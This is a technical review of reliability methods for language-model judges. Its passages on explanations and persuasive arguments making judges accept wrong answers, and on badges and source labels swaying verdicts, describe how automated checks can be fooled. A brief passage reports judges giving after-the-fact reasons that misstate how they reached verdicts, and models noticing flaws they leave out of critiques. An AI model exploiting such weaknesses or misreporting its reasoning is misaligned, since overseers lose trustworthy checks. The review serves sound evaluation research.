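| Question set | Qwen3-8B's answers, no search | Qwen3-8B's answers, with search | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, no search | Llama-3.1-70B's answers, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 87% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
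| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 15% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 35% | 86% | 24% | 53% |
| NQ-Open | 14% | 81% | 12% | 51% |

The increases are large, but a 20% error target is lenient. With search results, Qwen3-14B correctly judged 88% of Qwen3-8B's answers on PopQA, so it could meet the target without abstaining. At a 5% target, its coverage with search was between 0% and 21%.

The search results also seem to explain less of the gain in coverage than Badshah and colleagues attribute to them. In a check with Qwen3-8B as the judge, coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% target was 5% without search and 74% with it. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised coverage only to 7%, but using the second prompt without search results raised it to 57%. Most of the gain on this set may therefore come from the wording of the second prompt, which tells the judge to use its best judgement if the results are inconclusive.

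Search made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, most often when the results were only partly relevant or contradicted each other. The second cut-off lets the judge abstain after an unhelpful search.

To check an explanation, the equivalent of a search might be to fetch the payment record or rerun the lending model with a different postcode. The procedure for setting the two cut-offs would stay the same. However, the researchers' score is based on the probability of the verdict token, which many commercial models don't return.

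### "Trust or Escalate" and its successors

Jung and colleagues designed their method for judges that choose the better of two texts, and they count a judge's disagreement with people as an error. To get a better confidence score, they show the judge a few examples of human choices, record its probabilities, repeat this with up to five sets of examples, and average the results. They call this Simulated Annotators. On one set of chatbot answers, it lowered GPT-4's expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72.

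The method can also pass hard cases up a chain of judges. Mistral-7B, a small model, goes first. GPT-3.5 handles the cases where Mistral-7B is unsure, and GPT-4 handles those that remain. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, and the system abstains if none of them meets it. With a target of 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, the chain judged 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of trials, against a guaranteed 90%. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

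Using five sets of examples instead of one added little here. With one set, the chain covered 61% of comparisons and cost 34% less than sending every comparison to GPT-4 once. With five, it covered 63% and cost nearly three times as much as GPT-4 alone.

Several 2026 papers build on this work. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) also handles choices between two texts and uses an uncertainty score designed to cancel out the judge's bias towards one option.

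Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, address cases where higher confidence doesn't go with higher agreement. They found this with Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena, even when it used Simulated Annotators. Their solution is to train a small network to produce the confidence score. The network sees pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people (score sᵢ) and one where it didn't (score sⱼ), and training minimises

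log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ − γ)/0.1))

where γ is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a small loss of 0.31. If the scores are the wrong way round, the loss is 3.05. The training also adjusts the margin, because a wide one is hard to achieve on noisy data.

On the chatbot answers, this raised the AUROC of Llama3-70B from 0.62 to 0.70. The next table shows how often a chain of three open models met a target of 85% agreement. The method's guarantee is that the target is met at least 90% of the time.

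| Dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) | 91% | 95% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90% | 93% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 74% | 79% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless answers) | 47% | 52% |

The learned score was better on all four datasets but still fell far short of the guarantee on two. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise with agreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee from fixed-sequence testing only requires the order of the cut-offs to be fixed in advance, so a bad ranking should reduce coverage without breaking it. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a trial counts as failed whenever the observed agreement in the test sample is below 85%, even if the true rate is above 85%.

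The learned score also requires a lot of computation. As described, it needs one run of the judge for every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples, so five annotators with five examples each would require 155 runs per comparison.

When a judge chooses among several texts, the meaning of a probability depends on the number of candidates. A probability of 0.4 is a strong preference among 20 candidates, but with two it means that the judge prefers the other one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that a single cut-off met its target in 82% of trials with 5 candidates but only 50% with 20.

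One method splits the decision into two stages. The first checks how highly the judge ranked people's preferred text in labelled cases, to find how long a shortlist must be to include that text 90% of the time. The second chooses the best candidate from the shortlist, but only if it is far enough ahead of the next one, with a cut-off that allows 10% errors. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement with people. With ten candidate summaries and the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the method made a choice in 70% of cases and met the target in 97% of trials, compared with 56% and 76% for the best single-stage version.

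This could help a developer pick the best of ten draft explanations, but it has no obvious use for a judge that only has to call one explanation sound or flawed. Every one of these methods except *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* measures agreement with people's preferences and would need labels based on accuracy before it could be used to screen for flaws.

### When new explanations differ from the labelled ones

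All these guarantees assume the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, explainer or judge requires a new calibration.

The method tolerates some kinds of change. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months. Although many of the pages were different, the error rates stayed below their targets and coverage changed by at most six percentage points. Jung and colleagues set their cut-offs using answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from others, and the method still met its targets in over 90% of trials. However, both groups contained many chatbots, so differences between them could average out. Fiedler's judge could barely tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the method may have much more trouble with a single new explainer.

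Changing the task is riskier. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) moved fixed cut-offs from one dataset to another and found that the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

Saeed and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters in such cases. They used small decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed list of options in one step. They set cut-offs on familiar tasks, then ran 27 tests for each model on tasks with new subjects, different class frequencies or altered lists of options. The table gives the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded a 10% target.

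| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Score learned from several signals | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

A plausible reason is that the learned score takes into account the number of options and the gap between the top two. The same probability means something different with 77 options than with two.

Saeed and colleagues got the fewest violations by using a second labelled set from different tasks and applying the stricter of the two cut-offs everywhere. With a slightly different learned score, this method violated the target in three tests for the smaller model and two for the larger. On the larger model, it lowered coverage from 60% to 53%. They noticed this only while analysing their results, so they present it as a finding that still needs confirmation.

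A system can also look safe at a strict target only because it abstains on almost everything. The main version of their system had no violations at 5% for this reason. With 60 to 350 accepted cases in the test half, the bound drops below 5% only if the observed error rate is below about 2% or 3%.

A sensible precaution for a lender would be to keep labelling a small random sample of the letters that the judge passes. If the first 59 have no flaws, that would support a flawed share below 5% among the new letters, regardless of the results on the old ones. But if the lender keeps checking the count as labels come in, it needs a stricter bound, for the same reason as someone who tries many cut-offs.

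### Why 0.9 from one judge is not 0.9 from another

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a cheap decision model called JEV with larger models on two benchmarks for judges. These are the error rates among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9:

| Benchmark | JEV | GPT-6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| JudgeBench | 6.5% | 2.0% |

A score of 0.9 from JEV was safer than the same score from the other judge on the first benchmark and riskier on the second. JEV's 6.5% error rate is based on only nine errors, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a developer who switches judges and keeps the threshold at 0.9 could easily double or halve the error rate without noticing.

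Judges that give only a verdict also have a threshold, but it is hidden. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models judge whether responses violated human rights. With one prompt, a model called Fanar missed about 20 violations for every false alarm. When the prompt included examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. Another judge had more false alarms than missed violations with every prompt. Adding examples mostly shifted the judges' thresholds and didn't consistently improve their agreement with people.

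*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes comparing two judges at their default settings as comparing arbitrary points on two different curves. For example, on Rahman and colleagues' records of AI agents, GPT-5.5 caught more failed runs than Claude Opus 4.6 but also raised more false alarms. We can't tell from this which model is better at separating failed runs from successful ones, because Claude might catch just as many failures if it flagged runs as readily.

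*A Judge Should Know What Changed* suggests asking each judge for a graded score and applying the cut-off outside the model. A developer could then set each judge's cut-off so that it flags 10% of sound explanations, and compare the judges' detection rates. An ROC curve gives a fuller comparison by plotting each judge's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every cut-off. One judge may be better at low false alarm rates and the other at high ones, which AUROC, the area under this curve, would not show.

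If the judges can abstain, they can be compared by plotting each one's error rate among accepted verdicts against its coverage. An error rate of 5% at 30% coverage isn't necessarily better than 8% at 70%, because the first judge's accepted verdicts may include only the easy cases.

Matching the rates at which judges flag sound explanations may be impossible to do exactly if a judge uses only a few scores. A judge that only gives scores of 80, 90 or 95 may flag 4% of sound explanations at one cut-off and 17% at the next. The developer can compare the judges at one of those rates, or flag a random share of the explanations that fall between the two cut-offs.

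Both judges should also read the same explanations, so that the comparison is paired. Suppose that at a false alarm rate of 10%, judge A catches 80 of 100 flaws and judge B catches 70. If both catch the same 62, then A alone catches 18 and B alone catches 8. The judges differ only on these 26 flaws, so only these can show which judge is better. If the judges were equally good, each of the 26 would be as likely to be caught by A as by B, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen about 7.6% of the time. So a ten-point lead on 100 flaws is suggestive but not conclusive.

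The test treats the cut-offs as fixed, so the developer should set them on separate labelled cases. Alternatively, the developer can use a *paired bootstrap*, which runs thousands of rounds. Each round draws explanations at random with replacement, keeps both judges' scores for each one, sets the cut-offs again, and recomputes the difference.

Comparing judges also matters for escalation, because a second judge is useful only if it corrects the first judge's errors. Where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong. Escalating only low-confidence items misses confident errors, and a second judge might not correct those anyway. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three language models voting together repeated 73 of 84 confident errors made by a decision model.

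### A system that certifies or declines

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared abstaining systems at equal coverage. In their system, one model answers a problem and a second model, the formalizer, rewrites the reasoning as small steps, each with a stated justification. Language models then judge the steps. If the steps pass, the system certifies the answer. Otherwise, it tries to repair them or declines.

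The researchers ran the system three times on 100 graduate-level science questions, using small open models. The system certified answers in 35% of attempts (its coverage), and 87.6% of those answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the first answers. It certified 92 correct answers in 300 attempts, while the first answers included about 169 correct ones, so the higher accuracy didn't come from solving more problems. The gain also depends on how often the model's first answers are wrong. On easier mathematics problems, where 96.7% of first answers were already right, certification raised accuracy by less than two points and declined 13% of attempts.

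The checking used about as many output tokens as answering each question eight times, so Gupta and colleagues compared it with a simple vote that accepted an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. The vote happened to accept 35% of questions, the same share as the certifying system, and 82.9% of its accepted answers were right. A paired bootstrap interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −8.2 to +18.5 points. The checking steps may improve accuracy, but 100 questions are too few to tell. Matching the two methods on output tokens also favors the certifying system, which reads far more text than the vote does. With input tokens included, it used as many tokens as 19 attempts.

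The declines are hard to interpret because a case can fail before it reaches a judge. In a separate run of 100 problems with a weaker setup, 12 ended in software errors. In 52 of the 88 that finished, the formalizer never produced a valid set of steps, and it rejected another 15 itself, so no judge saw those 67 cases. The main runs had a similar problem, with 112 of the 300 attempts ending in errors, usually because a model got stuck in a loop.

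Coverage of 35% is therefore a poor measure of how often the judges were unsure. Replacing the formalizer with another model raised coverage from 14.5% to 30% with the same judges. Anyone who runs such a system should count software failures, rejections and uncertain verdicts separately, because a person who receives a declined explanation will otherwise assume that a judge found something wrong with it.

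When judges rejected a step, they most often complained of a hidden premise, which made up 44% of the 4,547 recorded issues. Nobody checked how many of these complaints were justified. The system can also get past an objection by adding an assumption it considers standard, such as a choice of units. Of the 54 answers certified without added assumptions, 52 were right, compared with 40 of the 51 that needed them. The two groups contain different questions, so the assumptions may not have caused the difference, but an added assumption seems like a good reason to escalate.

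For explanations, it matters whether the certified reasoning was sound as well as whether the answer was right. Gupta and colleagues gave all 105 certified reasoning chains to a stronger outside model, GPT-5.6 Terra, without the correct answers. It accepted 71. In 25 cases the answer was right but the outside model rejected the reasoning, usually because a required step had no support. No person checked those rejections, and the outside model saw a shortened version of each chain, so some of the gaps may not exist in the full chains.

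## What sways a judge apart from accuracy

A model often gives an answer and an explanation together, and the explanation can change a judge's verdict on the answer without adding any evidence. Cai and colleagues measured this with a benchmark called JUPE. They kept each image, question and answer fixed and changed only the accompanying text. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and the explanations. The 14 judges had no reference and chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

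| Text shown with the answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Ordinary explanations lowered the detection rate by 12.7 to 13.8 points. Persuasive arguments, which used 41 techniques such as compliments and threats, did not lower it any further. How rhetorical a technique was did not correlate with how well it worked.

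The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, which kept the drop in overall accuracy below two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. Someone tracking only accuracy would hardly have noticed the change.

The explanations also changed verdicts that had looked certain. Of the wrong answers a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% passed when they came with an explanation, compared with 10% with filler. Filler made the judges slightly stricter on average, and reasoning about a different question made them much stricter, so support for the particular answer seems to be what sways them.

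### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

The judges might have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone, distinguishes between these possibilities.

In the theory, a judge forms some level of suspicion about each answer. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the levels vary, so those for wrong and correct answers form two overlapping bell curves, which are assumed to be equally wide. The judge rejects an answer if the level of suspicion is above a cut-off. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), which measures how well the judge can tell wrong answers from correct ones. The *criterion*, c, describes the position of the cut-off. In Cai and colleagues' version, c is 0 when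 the cut-off is midway between the centres, and becomes more negative as the judge becomes more willing to accept answers.

Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, but the two error rates are enough to calculate both quantities. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. Put the centres at d′/2 for wrong answers and −d′/2 for correct ones, and the cut-off at −c. Then z(detection rate) = d′/2 + c and z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 + c. Solving these gives:

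d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = ½ [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here is the calculation for one of the judges, Gemma 3-12B:

| | No explanation | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection rate | 46.9% | 21.9% |
| False alarm rate | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| z(detection rate) | −0.078 | −0.776 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.565 | −1.243 |
| d′ | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| c | −0.32 | −1.01 |

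Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was poor to begin with (a d′ of 0.49, or an AUROC of about 0.63) and barely changed. But its cut-off moved by 0.69 standard deviations, and it caught fewer than half as many wrong answers as before.

Averaged over all 14 judges, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, and 12 of the judges shifted towards acceptance. The average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, but the confidence intervals run from roughly −0.2 to +0.3, so a modest change in either direction is possible.

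Although d′ stayed steady, the shift made a pass from Gemma weaker evidence that an answer was right. A pass multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by 0.74 without an explanation and by 0.87 with one. If a judge gives graded scores, a developer could correct much of the shift by setting the threshold on labelled answers that come with explanations. A threshold set on answers without explanations would be too lenient for these.

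### Judges that resisted, and prompts that helped a little

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Gemini's criterion moved slightly towards rejection, by about the same amount for real explanations as for filler, so the content made little difference. Luna's d′ rose with explanations but also with filler, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from the explanations' content.

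Cai and colleagues repeated the test with 120 questions about objects in everyday scenes, using explanations by Grok 4.6. Justifications lowered Luna's detection rate by about 4 points and Gemini's by about 2, compared with an average of 20 points for the open models. Justifications may therefore sway stronger judges less.

Knowing the right answer only partly protects a judge from persuasive arguments for a wrong one. On 70 easy questions, the judges answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly, but such arguments still lowered their detection rate from 84% to 77%.

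The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the prompts of ten judges. Persuasive explanations had lowered these judges' detection rate from 40.2% to 24.4%. An instruction to be conservative about accepting answers raised it to 30.4%, and an instruction to work out the answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might bias or persuade the judge had almost no effect. About three-quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two small Gemma models. That instruction also raised the false alarm rate from 11.3% to 14.3%, as one would expect if it mostly moved back the judges' cut-off for accepting answers.

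The instruction to answer first may not have had a fair test. The prompt still required a single letter as output, and the commercial judges ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they had little chance to work out an answer. Solving the problem in a separate call, as Zheng and colleagues did with mathematics questions, might work better.

### Does this happen with text?

The evidence in JUPE is an image, while the explanation is text. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that models that process both rely too heavily on language, so a judge that compares two texts, such as a loan letter and an application form, may be harder to mislead. But explanations had a stronger effect when the researchers merged the answer and the explanation into a single response, which made the task more like judging a real explanation. In that format, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers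 by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the usual format.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied *error verifiability*, which is whether an explanation helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, in a text-only setting. Three small commercial models judged answers to mathematics and factual questions, first from the answer alone and then with the explanation. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge had been right about it without the explanation. They defined v_bal as the judge's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups with equal weight. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right ones, so its v_bal is 0.5.

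To compare the models with people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 students assess answers to 40 competition mathematics questions. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The models' accuracy rose from 55.0% without explanations to 84.8% with them. The 55.0% is low largely because of how the researchers chose the questions, half of which the models had already misjudged from the answer alone. When the models had a short space to reason but no explanation, they were right 85.0% of the time.

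Explanations helped these judges about as much as a chance to think did, whereas in JUPE they mostly made judges more lenient. A likely reason is that the working in a mathematical explanation is evidence a judge can check line by line. A description of an image, or of what happened inside a lending model, gives a judge much less to check from the text, so JUPE may be the better guide for those explanations.

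Among the seven models that Zhu and colleagues compared, the most accurate tended to have the lowest v_bal, mainly because judges did worse on those models' wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining errors are on harder questions. But the researchers also followed a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training, looking at wrong answers to school mathematics questions that the judges had accepted without an explanation. Once shown the explanation, the judges rejected 71.7% of these answers from before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60.2% of those from after. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes all explanations more fluent, which removes clues that something is wrong.

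Rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler words had no consistent benefit, and neither did making the lowest-confidence answers sound less certain. Adding new information did raise v_bal. For mathematics, adding notes on where other attempts at the same question disagreed raised it by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and marking the doubtful ones in the text raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

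### Order, and judges that are consistently wrong

When a judge compares two texts, the order in which they appear can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues showed each pair to 21 judges in both orders, so a judge without a position bias would choose the first text half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in 69% of its judgements, Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 63% and GPT-5.4 in 58%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a point of 50%. (Models that normally reason before answering had this turned off, so they may do better in ordinary use.)

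Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the most consistent judges. Their test–retest reliability, which measures a judge's agreement with itself on repeated items, was 0.99. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency–bias paradox. It arises because a judge that always picks the first text agrees with itself perfectly. Qwen's verdicts had a kappa of only 0.29 with the labels on JudgeBench, a benchmark of objectively right and wrong answers.

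Judges may fall back on position when they can't tell which text is better. For the median judge, swapping the order changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, which fits this idea. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but both are very accurate on JudgeBench, so its items may not have been hard for them.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring position bias and doing at least three repeated runs before using a judge. They would not call a judge with a test–retest score above 0.95 reliable unless its position bias is also below 0.10, which means it favours neither position more than 60% of the time. A judge that reads one explanation at a time has no pair to swap, but the options in its prompt still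 have an order, so Cai and colleagues shuffled their four labels.

Agreement with human labels doesn't prove that a judge is valid either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that judges blind to the quality they were supposed to assess still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. The paper also criticises some bias research for testing only edits that should leave the verdict unchanged. A judge that accepts every text would pass these tests, so developers also need to test edits that should change the verdict, such as planted flaws.

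### Length, confident tone and badges

In studies from 2023, judges often preferred longer answers, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01. They caution that they used only one prompt for comparing texts. The correlation also doesn't hold quality fixed, so a preference for length could be hidden if the longer answers were worse.

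*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests length more directly, though with five small, fairly old open models. Most comparisons used two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither should have been preferred. The researchers then padded one with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, and measured how far the verdicts shifted towards it.

| Instructions to the judge | Shift towards padded text | Shift towards confident text |
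| --- | --- | --- |
| Give a verdict and a brief reason | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Collect evidence first, then score | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

The two studies may be consistent if length matters mostly when a judge has little other information. Listing criteria made the problem worse, and the researchers think a confident tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency.

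In the evidence-first method, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the texts using only these notes. Judges using this method called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" would have scored perfectly on this test, so the test doesn't show that the method can still find the better text when there is one.

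The researchers also attached credible-looking but uninformative badges to the summaries. When three judges changed their verdicts under the ordinary prompt, nearly all the changes were towards the badge, though this doesn't show how many verdicts changed. In another test, the judges first saw false labels saying whether a language model or older software had written each summary, then saw the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. With the evidence-first method, they changed 5% to 22%. The simplest remedy is to remove badges and source labels before judging.

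Citing an authority seems to add little to an explanation's effect on a judge. In JUPE, arguments that cited an authority lowered the detection rate by about 11 to 12 points, slightly less than plain justifications did.

### Reasons written after the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* suggests that developers often won't notice these influences by reading the judge's reasons. When one summary had padding, 30% to 55% of the ordinary judges' explanations used language that matched the padding, such as by treating extra length as detail. For a confident tone, the share was 48% to 67%. The evidence-first method reduced both shares to about a quarter or less.

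The paper also reports that when misleading labels didn't change a judge's verdict, the text of its explanation still changed greatly. The size of this change is doubtful, because the stated formula implies a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6 between the explanations given with and without the misleading labels, whereas two texts about the same summary would normally score well above 0. Still, if changing a label leads a judge to give different reasons for the same verdict on the same texts, at least one set of reasons isn't a full account of how it reached that verdict.

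The prompts may be partly responsible. Both the ordinary prompt and the one with criteria have the model give its verdict before its explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't influence the verdict. Putting the explanation first makes that influence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### The output format

The format of the verdict can move a judge's cut-off about as much as an explanation can. In one test, Cai and colleagues had six open judges assess answers that came without explanations. When the judges rated the answers from 0 to 3 instead of choosing among the four verbal labels, the average rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for wrong answers and from 0.69 to 0.82 for correct ones.

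In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked inside five open models to find out why a judge's verdict can change with the answer format. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

The researchers took pairs of prompts that should get different ratings. They ran the model on one prompt, then replaced a few of its internal signals with those from the other to see which ones accounted for the difference in ratings. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections accounted for nearly all of the difference, while randomly chosen connections accounted for almost none. They then repeated the test with yes-or-no versions of the prompts. Some components, mostly in the middle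 and later layers, were active in both formats, while others near the end of the network were specific to one.

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the model forms one underlying judgement, which format-specific components then unreliably translate into an answer such as "3" or "No". When they disabled the shared components, the models could no longer judge. In four of the five models, this harmed factual knowledge less than disabling the same number of random components did, so the shared components seem to be fairly specific to judging.

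In principle, a developer could read the underlying judgement instead of the written verdict, but this requires access to the model's internals. With a commercial judge, it is more practical to choose a format before collecting labelled cases and to set a new threshold if the format changes.

The format requested can also make a program lose some verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 mostly older models for verdicts in four formats. Apart from the smallest models, nearly all could put the verdict in double brackets or include it in a block of JSON, a format that programs can read. Few consistently returned the JSON with nothing around it, and asking for the verdict at the end of the text gave uneven results. A program that screens explanations should count an unreadable verdict as missing, never as a pass.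 Biskupski and Kleber also found that the best style of prompt depended heavily on the model, so a prompt that works well with one judge needs testing again with another.

### What repeated runs can and can't fix

If a judge's score has a constant bias and some independent random variation, the expected squared error of an average over n runs is

bias² + variance/n

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first as it is.

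Repeating a yes-or-no judgment and taking the majority verdict can make a bias harder to see. Suppose a judge flags one flaw in 70% of runs because it sometimes misses the flaw, and another in 30% because the surrounding text is so convincing. A majority vote over nine independent runs flags the first flaw about 90% of the time and the second about 10%. If the two flaws are equally common, the vote leaves the overall detection rate at 50% but makes the verdicts look much more consistent.

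Averaging a judge's verdicts over several runs removes only the biases that differ between runs. Swapping two texts changes their positions, so position bias can cancel out. Varying the format or wording of the prompt can help in the same way, as it did when Naik and colleagues combined different prompts for checking proofs. But a plausible explanation is the same in every run, so averaging doesn't remove its influence. Using several different judges may not help much either, since 12 of the 14 judges in JUPE shifted towards acceptance. New justifications that Gemini 3 Flash wrote for the same answers lowered the average detection rate by 12.4 points, almost exactly as much as those by GPT-5.4 mini, and mostly swayed the same judges.

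## Models judging themselves and models like them

The explainer is often the most convenient judge of its own explanations, because it already has the facts of the case in its prompt. Using it this way is called *self-evaluation*. Developers also often pick a judge from the same model family as the explainer, or train a small explainer on a larger model's texts and then use the larger model as the judge.

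### Why a model might catch its own errors

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. Judging an explanation is sometimes easier than writing one for the same reason. A model may wrongly write "52%" in the middle of a loan letter, then get the right figure when given a second prompt to do only the division.

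Models also carry some information about which of their answers are wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) measured this by showing a model a question and one of its own answers, then asking whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "True" is called P(True). With the right prompt format, large models' P(True) scores were fairly well calibrated, and the scores improved when the model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question.

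On hard questions, P(True) can be much weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested it with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The rank correlation between P(True) and correctness was 0.19, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.45, so P(True) may have carried no information. The correlation was 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, but 50 questions are too few to distinguish the three measures reliably.

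In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques, including critiques of their own answers. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. But the researchers found signs that even large models could detect flaws they didn't mention in their critiques.

### Why it might miss them

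A model can miss an error in its own writing because of the same gap in knowledge that caused the error. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a credit check lowers someone's score only if it turns up something bad. The model will write this in the loan letter, and when it judges the letter, it will mark the sentence as correct. Telling the model to be more careful doesn't give it the missing fact.

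*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how badly this can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a judge marks 100 true-or-false questions using its own answers, 84 of which are right. Model A gets the same 84 right and 6 more. Model B gets the 84 right and 12 more. The judge marks A's 6 extra right answers as wrong and accepts the 10 wrong answers that A shares with it, so A scores 94. B scores 88 for the same reason, although it got 96 right and A got 90.

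Huang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), found that asking models to review and revise their reasoning without outside feedback, such as a test result or a record, could make their answers worse. In a survey from the same year, Kamoi and colleagues found no consensus that models can reliably fix their own mistakes without such feedback.

Models seem to have trouble finding their errors rather than admitting them. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) gave models a correct fix to a draft that broke an instruction, such as one to write in capital letters. A program had confirmed both the mistake and the fix. Models that had written the draft earlier in the same conversation rejected 15.3% of the fixes, while models seeing the draft for the first time rejected 20.4%. With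 only 85 drafts, the interval for the difference runs from −12.9 to +2.7 points. This study found no sign that models defend their own writing against a valid correction, though it tested only four mid-tier models on simple mistakes.

Models that reason before answering often check and revise their work along the way, so the errors in their final answers are ones that this checking missed. The same model could easily miss them again when reviewing its answer. Ding put 48 GPQA questions to three Claude models that reason internally, asking each model every question ten times. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least eight times on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. This evidence is indirect because Ding repeated the questions rather than asking the models to review an answer.

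### Separating preference from ignorance

A judge might approve a related model's flawed text for several reasons, which call for different remedies. If the judge scores its own writing too highly, almost any other model would be a better judge. If it also scores related models' writing too highly, the replacement has to come from another family. The judge and the explainer may also make the same factual error. Models from competing companies sometimes share such errors, so switching judges may not help, and somebody has to provide outside evidence.

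A judge may pick its own answer because that answer really is better, so the simplest test of self-preference, counting how often this happens, doesn't work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" judgement of the answer's quality from the score the judge gives it.

Even that can mistake ignorance for vanity. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of any answer to that question. Their test takes cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and computes

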